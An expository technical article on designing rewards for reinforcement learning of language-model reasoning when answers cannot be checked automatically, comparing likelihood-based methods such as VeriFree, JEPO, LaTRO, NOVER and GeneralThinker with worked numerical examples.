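# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning on free-form questions whose answers cannot be checked automatically

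## Why free-form answers are hard to reward, and how reinforcement learning trains reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have relied on it to teach large language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. Training makes the chains of thought that led to good answers more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

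Most of this training uses mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. No such program exists for explanations, essays and proofs in prose. Examples of good reasoning to copy are also scarce, because raw training data rarely contains chains of thought (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*). A developer typically has only a question and one acceptable answer, and has to derive the reward from those.

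### One question a program can mark and one it cannot

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalReasoning*, used a language model to turn web documents into 2.8 million questions, with a reference answer wherever the document supported one. One question is how fast a stream flows if a boat that does 10 km/h in still water covers 24 km downstream in the time it needs for 16 km upstream. Solving 24/(10 + v) = 16/(10 − v) gives v = 2. A verifier, an automatic procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, takes a few lines of code here. Lambert describes a common convention in which the model puts its final answer in a typeset box. A pattern search extracts the contents, and the reward is 1 if they equal 2 and 0 otherwise.

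Another question in the same dataset is how resistance differs between laminar and turbulent flow in a tube, how the velocity profile changes in the transition, and what part viscosity, density and eddy viscosity play. A good answer takes a paragraph. One might begin with smooth layers sliding past each other and a parabolic profile, and another with eddies that mix the fluid and flatten the profile. Both could earn full marks without sharing a sentence, but a character-by-character comparison with the reference answer would give each of them 0, the same score as nonsense. Counting shared words also fails, because an answer that swaps "laminar" and "turbulent" throughout would be wrong but still contain all the right words.

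String matching can fail even on short answers. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of "pi" and "3.1415926", which a strict match treats as different. Mathematics datasets solve this with programs that test whether two expressions are equivalent, but nobody has a comparable program for two paragraphs about turbulence. Tang and colleagues therefore propose a practical definition, in which data is unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify its ground-truth answer. They concede that the boundary is often blurry. It depends on the available tools as much as on the subject. For example, a prose proof is unverifiable in this sense, but a computer can check it once it is translated into Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

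A question can have a reference answer without having a verifier, and vice versa. Unit tests, for example, can verify a program when no single correct program exists to compare it with. The question about flow has a reference answer but no verifier, which is the more common case in the dataset. Yuan and colleagues found that 10.7% of their questions had a one-word reference answer, 20.0% had one of two to nine words, 50.9% had one of ten words or more, and the rest had none. A reference answer is at best one good answer, and sometimes only part of one. Yuan and colleagues warn that the long ones are often a brief summary or a set of useful clues, with some noise.

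### The chain of thought as an action

Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the chain of thought, $a$ for the model's answer and $a^\star$ for the reference answer. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over the texts it can write, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The policy draws a chain from $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ and then an answer from $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$. A reward $R$ scores the result, and training looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward:

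$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(z, a)\right]$$

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat each token as a separate action and note that when only the finished response earns a score, every token before the last has a reward of zero. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Back to Basics* that the whole output may as well count as one action, and this simplification preserved performance in their experiments. A plain method called REINFORCE also beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate. PPO is more elaborate and trains a second model to estimate the value of partial texts. These experiments used human preferences about dialogue and summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning, but later work on reasoning rewards has largely kept the simple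 form.

REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method. For each sampled output it changes the weights by an amount

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the weights to make this chain and answer more likely. The factor $R - b$ sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline $b$ estimates the expected score on this question, so the update makes an output more likely if it scored above $b$ and less likely if it scored below. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates much less noisy, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output being scored.

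Every token in the output receives the same reward signal. If a chain of reasoning contains a mistake but still reaches a good answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the step that corrected it. Training favors the helpful steps over the rest only across many samples, which is one reason long chains are harder to train than short ones.

### Comparing four chains

The usual way to get a baseline is to sample several outputs for the same question and compare them. Suppose the policy writes four chains, each with an answer, for the question about flow, and a grader gives them scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.5.

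| Chain | Reward | Group advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The group advantage is the reward minus the group average. The update makes chain A more likely, leaves B alone, and makes C and D less likely. The leave-one-out version compares each reward with the average of the other three, which for A is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.37. Because this baseline excludes A's own reward, the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased. Lambert shows that for a group of size $G$ the leave-one-out advantage is always the group advantage times $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, so the two differ only in step size.

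GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, goes further and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the table, this would turn +0.40 into about +1.57. If the four rewards were instead 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the best answer would be only 0.01 above the average, but division would turn that into +1.41, almost as strong a push. With free-form answers, a gap that small may just be noise in the grading. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division for a related reason, but also notes that hard questions on which a single chain succeeded would then carry less weight.

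When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Exact matching would cause this for the question about flow, because all four chains would score 0.

Work on free-form answers uses the word "advantage" in two senses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it means how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation, which the group advantage estimates. An advantage-style reward instead measures improvement over the no-reasoning baseline, the score that the reference answer gets when the model writes no chain. Suppose the rewards in the table were scores of the reference answer after each chain, and its score without a chain were 0.6. Chain B would then have an advantage-style reward of −0.1, although its group advantage is zero. If the score without a chain were 0.95, all four chains would have lowered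 the reference answer's score, but chain A would still have a group advantage of +0.40.

### Log-probability, perplexity and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write. If it gives the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, each given the tokens before it, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1. This product shrinks quickly as texts get longer. For a hundred tokens at 0.5 each, it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is −2.3 for the three-token answer and −69 for the hundred-token text.

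Perplexity puts answers of different lengths on one scale. It averages the log-probability over the tokens, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|a^\star|}\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\right)$$

where $|a^\star|$ is the number of tokens. For the three-token answer the result is 2.15. The model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 2.15 candidates, so lower is better. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts one particular wording. It is no direct measure of whether the answer the model would write itself is right.

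Supervised fine-tuning optimizes this quantity without trial and error, by training the model to reproduce the reference answer directly from the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.4% after supervised fine-tuning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raised it to 42.7%. On proofs, where no right-or-wrong reward was available, supervised fine-tuning did help. Perplexity fell from 3.62 for the starting model, which wrote a chain of thought first, to 3.04 for the fine-tuned model, which did not. Any reward for reasoning on long answers has to beat supervised fine-tuning's result on proofs to be worth using. Tang and colleagues show that their training objective, which is based on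 the log-probability of the reference answer, reduces exactly to supervised fine-tuning when there is no chain of thought, so a policy whose chains shrink to nothing during training has gone back to imitating reference answers.

Log-probabilities also give a way of limiting how far training moves the model. Developers often subtract a drift penalty from the reward:

$$R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, a \mid x)}$$

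Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty". With $\beta$ at 0.001, the value Tang and colleagues chose, the penalty subtracts 0.02 from the reward of an output whose log-probability has risen by 20 since the start of training.

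Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model, because text loses coherence without it. Lambert's lecture slides say that many projects that train reasoning with verifiers have switched it off, but that limits on drift are returning in another form as models learn to use tools. Omitting the penalty is fairly safe with a verifier for arithmetic, which is hard to exploit. Most rewards for free-form answers are easier to exploit, so the case for keeping some limit on drift is stronger.

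### From known answers to ordinary text

Rewarding chains according to the answers they reach is an older idea than o1. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a handful of worked examples. The model wrote a chain and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the chains that reached the known answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until performance levelled off. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a chain leading to it, and trained on that chain as if there had been no hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

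Zelikman and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to the policy gradient. The reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, so a failed chain has no effect on the update, whereas a group advantage would make it less likely. The filter also assumes that chains that reach the right answer are better than chains that don't, but CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a blind guess passes one time in five.

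STaR needed known answers to match against, but its successor Quiet-STaR (2024) does not. The model generates a short thought alongside each token of a text, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains. The reward is the log-likelihood of the words that actually come next, so any passage of writing can supply a reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues list later projects that rewarded reasoning chains at selected points in pretraining text and in unlabelled books.

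Likelihood is one of four sources of reward when there is no verifier. It scores a chain of reasoning by how probable the reference answer becomes after it. A second source is a judge, a language model that scores another model's answer directly. Tang and colleagues declined to train on judges' scores because judges can be unreliable on long or specialised answers and policies tend to over-optimise against them. The third is a rubric, which gives the judge a list of criteria, often weighted, to mark against. The fourth is agreement among the model's own samples, which favours the most common answer. Yuan and colleagues tried this by counting identical boxed answers and discarding any response without one, so their version cannot score a free-form answer such as a paragraph about turbulence.

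## Turning a reference answer into a reward

Computing a likelihood reward, the probability-based score for a chain of thought, takes four steps:

1. The policy writes a chain of thought and stops where its own answer would begin.
2. The training program appends the reference answer to the chain.
3. The model processes the combined text once. This gives a probability for each token of the reference answer, given the question, the chain and the earlier tokens of the answer.
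4. A formula turns these probabilities into a single number.

The third step takes little compute. A model can process existing text in a single pass, but it needs a separate pass for every token it writes, because each token depends on the one before. The policy also doesn't have to write its own answer, and no second model has to be kept in memory to grade one. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives these savings as reasons for its version of the procedure, called VeriFree.

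In VeriFree, the chain meets the reference answer at an `<answer>` tag. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may merge the tag's closing bracket with whatever follows, so it can split the same tag differently before the model's own answer and before the reference answer. Training would then use token sequences that the policy does not produce. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the chain just before the closing bracket, because standard vocabularies have no token that joins the letter "r" to that bracket. When they ended the chain after the full tag instead, training became unstable.

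### Four ways to combine the token probabilities

Write $p_t$ for the probability of the $t$-th token of the reference answer, given everything before it, and $n$ for the number of tokens in the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare four rewards built from these probabilities. The log-probability reward adds up the logarithms:

$$R_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t$$

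The length-averaged log-probability reward divides this sum by $n$. The probability reward, which VeriFree uses, multiplies the probabilities:

$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

The average per-token probability reward adds them up and divides by $n$:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens. The model gives each token a probability of 0.50 after one chain of thought and 0.55 after a better one.

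| Reward | Tokens at 0.50 | Tokens at 0.55 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −138.6 | −119.6 | 19.1 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | −0.693 | −0.598 | 0.095 |
| Probability | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵² | 1 × 10⁻⁵² |
| Average per-token probability | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The better chain makes the whole answer about 190 million times more probable, but the probability reward is practically zero for both chains. Both values would round to exactly zero in the common 32-bit number format. Even with more precise arithmetic, an advantage of 10⁻⁵² would not change the weights.

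Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would bring the numbers back to a usable size but lose most of the information in them. If the reference answer has log-probabilities of −120, −125, −130 and −139 after four different chains, the first chain makes the answer about 150 times as probable as the second does, and the other three probabilities are all close to zero relative to the first. After division, the first chain would have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each, although the second chain is far better than the fourth.

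The log-probability and the average per-token probability both still work at this length, but the log-probability gives more weight to unlikely tokens. If a better chain raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-probability rises by 2.3, as much as if 24 tokens each went from 0.50 to 0.55. The same one-token change hardly affects the average per-token probability. A log-probability reward therefore depends heavily on the few words to which the model gives the lowest probability. These may be the crux of an argument, or just an unusual turn of phrase.

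### Reinforcing the chain and imitating the answer

With a likelihood reward, the model that writes the chain also supplies the score, so changing the weights changes the reward itself. This adds a second term to the policy gradient. The expected reward is a sum over all the chains the policy could write:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, R_\theta(z)$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the result is again an average over sampled chains:

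$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[R_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\right]$$

The first term is REINFORCE applied to the chain. The second leaves the chain as it is and makes the reference answer more probable after it. For the log-probability reward, this second term is

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{log}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$$

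which is the update of supervised fine-tuning, except that the model sees its own chain before the reference answer. The probability reward gives the same direction with a variable weight in front:

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$$

A likelihood reward teaches reasoning by training the policy to write chains of thought that lead to the reference answer. It also trains the policy to imitate the reference answer after whatever chain it has written, which does not teach reasoning.

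A baseline belongs only in the first term, which trains the chain. Subtracting the average reward there leaves the expected update unchanged because the policy sampled the chain. The same subtraction in the imitation term would change what the model learns, because the reference answer comes from the dataset. VeriFree therefore multiplies the chain's gradient by a leave-one-out advantage and the reference answer's gradient by the raw probability.

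The weight on imitation matters most after a bad reasoning chain. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a chain ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. The log-probability reward makes that chain less likely, but its imitation term still trains the model at full strength to answer 6 after it. They suspect that this teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning. With the probability reward, the weight is small because the model gives 6 a low probability after such a chain, so the update is close to zero.

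This protection fails on long answers. A 200-token reference answer has a negligible probability after any chain, good or bad, so the probability reward gives almost no weight to either imitation or reinforcement. The log-probability reward gives imitation a constant weight, so the model keeps learning, but it may mostly learn to imitate the reference answer.

### VeriFree: exact matching without sampling an answer

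For a fixed chain, the expected value of a 1-or-0 reward based on exact matching is the probability that the policy writes the reference answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^\star\}\right] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^\star\} = \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$$

The probability reward therefore has the same objective as exact matching and, on average, the same gradient, but it replaces a random draw with its expected value. If a chain leads to the reference answer 30% of the time, exact matching gives it 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, while the probability reward gives it 0.3 every time.

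Removing this randomness makes the updates less noisy. Let $\hat G_{\text{match}}$ and $\hat G_{\text{prob}}$ be the gradient estimates from a single sample under the two rewards. The second is the average of the first over the answers that could follow the chain, so the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_{\text{match}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a}(\hat G_{\text{match}} \mid z)\right] + \operatorname{Var}(\hat G_{\text{prob}})$$

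The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the probability reward never has the larger variance, although it still has noise from which chain is sampled. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a single sample without a baseline, and Tang and colleagues prove the corresponding result with leave-one-out baselines.

Zhou and colleagues tested VeriFree on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on about 61,000 questions from many fields, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The policy wrote eight chains per question, and training ran for 3,000 to 4,000 steps without a drift penalty. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. The tests were multiple-choice, including MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a small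 set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Model | Before training | Trained with verifier | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.7B | 17.7% | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4B | 24.7% | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 38.9% | 43.9% | 44.4% |

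On SuperGPQA, a larger graduate-level test, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Overall it did about as well as the verifier, which makes it a good substitute when answers are short. The 8B model trained with VeriFree also passed its verifier-trained counterpart in fewer steps, as expected from less noisy updates. Removing the leave-one-out baseline lowered the 1.7B model's MMLU-Pro score by more than three points. The 4B model's responses on MMLU-Pro grew from an average of 825 tokens to 1,241.

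Some of the gain over the starting models may have little to do with reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 5.2% to 36.2% for a model derived from Llama, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the low starting score to poor instruction-following. A separate run is better evidence that VeriFree teaches reasoning, because the 8B model still improved on mathematics tests when they removed all mathematics from the training data.

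They also report a correlation of 0.82 during training between accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the average probability of the reference answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if the probability is a poor guide to which of two chains is better.

There is little evidence on longer answers. Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B model on data that included longer reference answers, and it scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 63.5% from short answers alone. But questions contribute almost nothing to the update when their reference answers have a tiny probability, as long answers often do. The model may therefore have learned only from the short answers in the mix, and a multiple-choice test would not show whether it had also learned from the longer ones.

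### JEPO: averaging over chains

Tang and colleagues arrive at the log-probability reward from another direction. They treat the chain as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the question and the answer, and try to make the reference answer as probable as possible over all the chains the policy might write. The quantity to maximise is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\right]$$

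A finite sample of chains does not give an unbiased estimate of this quantity's gradient, because the logarithm sits outside the average. Jensen's inequality provides a way round the problem. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\right]$$

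The right-hand side is the expected log-probability reward. Maximising it raises a lower bound on the true objective. Tang and colleagues called their method JEPO, for Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization. Latent-variable methods often tighten such a bound by training a second model that is given the answer and generates chains of thought leading to it. JEPO doesn't use one, because a second large model would require too much extra computation.

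The bound is exact only when every chain makes the reference answer equally probable. Suppose the policy writes two chains, and the reference answer has a log-probability of −10 after the first and −20 after the second. The average of the logarithms is −15. The logarithm of the average probability is

$$\log \frac{e^{-10} + e^{-20}}{2} \approx -10.7$$

Half the time, this policy writes a chain that works. A more cautious policy that always reached −14 would score better on the first measure and much worse on the second. The plain log-probability reward therefore discourages risky lines of reasoning, even if some of them work.

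To get closer to the true objective, JEPO averages the probabilities of $n$ sampled chains before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

With $n = 1$ this is the ordinary log-probability reward. The bound never gets looser as $n$ grows, and under mild conditions it approaches the true objective. The advantage of a chain is the group's score minus the score of the group without that chain:

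$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_j) - \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_j)$$

For the two chains above, JEPO gives the good one an advantage of −10.7 − (−20) = +9.3 and the bad one −10.7 − (−10) = −0.7. The plain log-probability reward with a leave-one-out baseline would give them +10 and −10. JEPO therefore rewards the good chain almost as strongly but barely penalizes the bad one.

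The imitation term changes too. Differentiating the logarithm of the average gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_i)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z_j)}$$

The weights add up to 1, and in the example the good chain gets more than 99.99% of the weight. This answers much of Zhou and colleagues' objection to the single-sample form, the one about the apples. As long as one chain in the group leads to the right answer, the multi-sample form barely trains the model to imitate the reference answer after the other chains. If every chain is bad, the least bad one still gets nearly full weight.

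The variance tends to grow with the group size $n$, because all the chains share one score and their updates are therefore correlated. Tang and colleagues used four chains in most experiments. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that large groups are also harder to program efficiently, because no chain's reward is final until the program has scored all the others.

Several choices in the implementation affect how well JEPO works:

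- **Format.** Each output must contain a phrase announcing the final answer, or the program has nowhere to insert the reference answer. An output without the phrase receives a penalty of 10 and takes no part in the likelihood update. Smaller penalties made training less stable.
- **Scale.** Log-probability advantages cover a much wider range than right-or-wrong ones. JEPO divides them by their standard deviation and then cuts them off at −1 and +1. In the example above, this would turn +9.3 and −0.7 into +1 and about −0.14.
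- **Imitation.** A separate coefficient multiplies the imitation term. Values from 0 to 0.01 worked best for short mathematical answers, and values around 1 for long ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain for a short problem already contains the solution, whereas a chain for a proof is often an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

The low setting for short answers is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' concern. Tang and colleagues likewise suspect that too much imitation leads the model to memorise the reference answer regardless of its chain of thought.

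### LaTRO, NOVER and GeneralThinker

Other methods keep the basic procedure and change one part of it. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) introduced LaTRO, which builds a limit on drift into the reward. Its bound concerns the probability of the reference answer after chains from the frozen starting model. As Zhou and colleagues write it out, the reward for a chain is

$$R_{\text{LaTRO}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$$

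The last term is the usual drift penalty, applied only to the chain and with a coefficient of 1 instead of JEPO's 0.001. At this coefficient, the penalty can easily outweigh the gain on a short answer, because a reference answer that starts at a probability of 0.1 can gain at most 2.3 in log-probability.

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen3-4B. On a clean set of 12,000 mathematics problems, the differences were small. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 73.4% to 82.6% with LaTRO, 83.0% with JEPO, 83.8% with a rule-based verifier and 84.6% with VeriFree. But on their broader web data, JEPO's chains shrank until almost no reasoning was left, and the model ended up worse than it started. LaTRO showed a similar trend. Zhou and colleagues blame noisy data and the constant weight on imitation. They describe that weight as 1, far above the range that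 Tang and colleagues recommend for short answers, so the failure may reflect the setting more than a general problem with log-probability rewards.

*NOVER* (2025) puts the reward on a different scale. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it as a variant based on the geometric mean of per-token perplexities, which is the perplexity of the whole answer. In the 200-token example, perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.82. Perplexity ranks chains for the same question exactly as the length-averaged log-probability does, but the gaps between them differ. A 10% improvement lowers perplexity by 1 when it is 10 but by only 0.2 when it is 2, so a reward that uses perplexity directly puts more weight on answers the model predicts badly. *NOVER* needs only ordinary fine-tuning data and reports results 7.7% better than those of a same-sized model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1.

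Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, keep the log-probability reward but distribute it unevenly over the tokens of the chain. GeneralThinker computes how probable each token of the chain would be if the prompt already contained the reference answer, and compares this with the token's probability under the starting model without the answer. Tokens that the answer makes more probable receive more credit:

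$$A_t = A + \lambda\,|A|\,\omega_t$$

Here $A$ is the chain's advantage, $\omega_t$ is the token's relative score, which the method limits to between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. In a chain with an advantage of +0.8, tokens receive between 0.72 and 0.88. The correction can never turn a reward into a punishment. GeneralThinker also treats the reward as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, which removes the imitation term.

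In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, Piao and Park trained every version on the same 21,204 questions:

| Average accuracy | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability reward | GeneralThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mathematics and science tests | 28.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| Four general tests | 31.2% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 37.0% |

The log-probability reward alone beat the right-or-wrong reward on all four general tests. The further gain from token-level credit is less certain. More than half of the improvement in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a competition test where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. Every score on that test is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions, so the rise would be four more correct answers. Without the limits on $\omega_t$, token-level credit lowered the average on the general tests from 36.4% to 34.3%. Piao and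 Park also acknowledge that a token may score well for superficial reasons, such as giving the answer away.

### Whether to divide by the length of the answer

If the reward sums the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of averaging them, long answers dominate training. For example, if a better chain of thought raises every token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the summed reward rises by 1.9 for a 20-token answer and by 19 for a 200-token answer. With averaging, the reward rises by 0.095 for both. Averaging doesn't change how chains for the same question rank, because they share one reference answer. If the algorithm also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the answer's length cancels out of the chain's update.

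Tang and colleagues nonetheless advise against averaging. They argue that training should make the whole reference answer more probable, and they report that JEPO does not work well on proofs when log-probabilities are averaged. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the simpler single-sample reward and found that averaging made almost no difference on proofs. The final perplexity was 3.06 with averaging and 3.04 without.

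The multi-sample formula may explain the disagreement. Suppose the reference answer in the earlier example has 200 tokens. Dividing the log-probabilities by this length turns −10 and −20 into −0.05 and −0.10. The multi-sample formula then gives −0.0747, almost the same as the plain mean of −0.075, and the weights in the imitation term become 51% and 49% instead of nearly 100% and 0%. Averaging over tokens inside the formula therefore removes the benefit JEPO gets from using several chains. With a single-sample reward, a designer can choose either version according to how much long answers should count. JEPO should use the total log-probabilities, without dividing by length.

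### One wording among many good answers

All these rewards measure the probability of one particular text. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5. After one chain, the policy writes "1.6" 90% of the time and "8/5" 5% of the time, so it is right at least 95% of the time, but the probability reward is 0.05. After another chain, it writes "8/5" 30% of the time and is otherwise wrong, but training favours this chain because its reward is 0.30. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, concludes that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model-based verifiers but has the false negatives of exact matching.

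In principle, the reward could add up the probabilities of all answers equivalent to the reference. Tang and colleagues reject this as requiring too much computation, because the program would have to list every such answer, which is impossible when the answer is a paragraph long.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much it matters in mathematics that a reference gives only one wording of the correct answer. They used a trained model to generate answers to 12,000 problems and added those that a rule-based checker accepted to the training data as further correct answers. A 1.7B model trained on the larger set did only slightly better than one trained on single reference answers. They argue that training on one wording carries over to others because a pretrained model already has a general understanding of correctness, much as supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples teaches a model to follow instructions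 in general. The experiment supports this for short mathematical answers, which have few equivalent forms, but it is weak evidence about explanations and proofs.

A more general reply is that training only compares chains for the same question. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all answers equivalent to the reference answer. The log-probability reward then splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) = \log \pi_\theta(\mathcal{A} \mid x, z) + \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid \mathcal{A}, x, z)$$

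The first part measures how likely the policy is to give a good answer, and the second measures how likely a good answer is to use the reference wording. If the second part is the same for every chain, it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the baseline, so the absolute score can be very low without doing harm.

But a chain of thought can also raise the reward by making the reference answer's wording more likely, without making a good answer more likely. For example, it might include the opening sentence of a typical reference answer or use the dataset's usual notation. The possible gain is small when the reference answer is "8/5" but much larger when it is a 200-token explanation, because most of the explanation's tokens reflect choices of phrasing. The problem is therefore most serious for free-form answers, where likelihood rewards are also most needed.

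Some likelihood formulas separate good answers from bad ones better than others. The review *Checking the Checkers* reports that RLPR, which uses the average per-token probability, ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier. It also reports that likelihood-based rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

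*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes scoring the policy's own answer by the expected probability that the model would generate the reference answer given that answer. For example, the model should assign a fairly high probability to "8/5" after writing "1.6", and a lower one after writing "1.7". This gives partial credit for answers that agree with the reference answer in substance. However, the reward depends on how well the policy's own probabilities reflect which answers agree, and it requires sampling an extra answer per chain. It is also still the probability of a complete reference answer, so it shrinks towards zero as the reference answer gets longer, as VeriFree's reward does.

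## Measuring improvement over answering without reasoning

A likelihood reward depends on the question as well as the chain of thought, so a high score may only mean that the reference answer was easy to predict. The answer "Paris" to an easy geography question is probable after almost any chain, while a paragraph about turbulence has a tiny probability even after an excellent chain.

Suppose the policy writes two chains for each of two questions. The log-probabilities of the reference answers are:

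| Question and chain | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chain 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| A, chain 2 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| B, chain 1 | −60 | −40 | +20 |
| B, chain 2 | −60 | −45 | +15 |

By raw log-probability, both of A's chains rank above both of B's. But A's chains do harm. Even the better one cuts the probability of the reference answer from 13.5% to 5.0%, whereas B's first chain makes its reference answer about 485 million times as probable. Subtracting the no-reasoning baseline puts B's chains first:

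$$R_{\text{adv}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z) - \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x)$$

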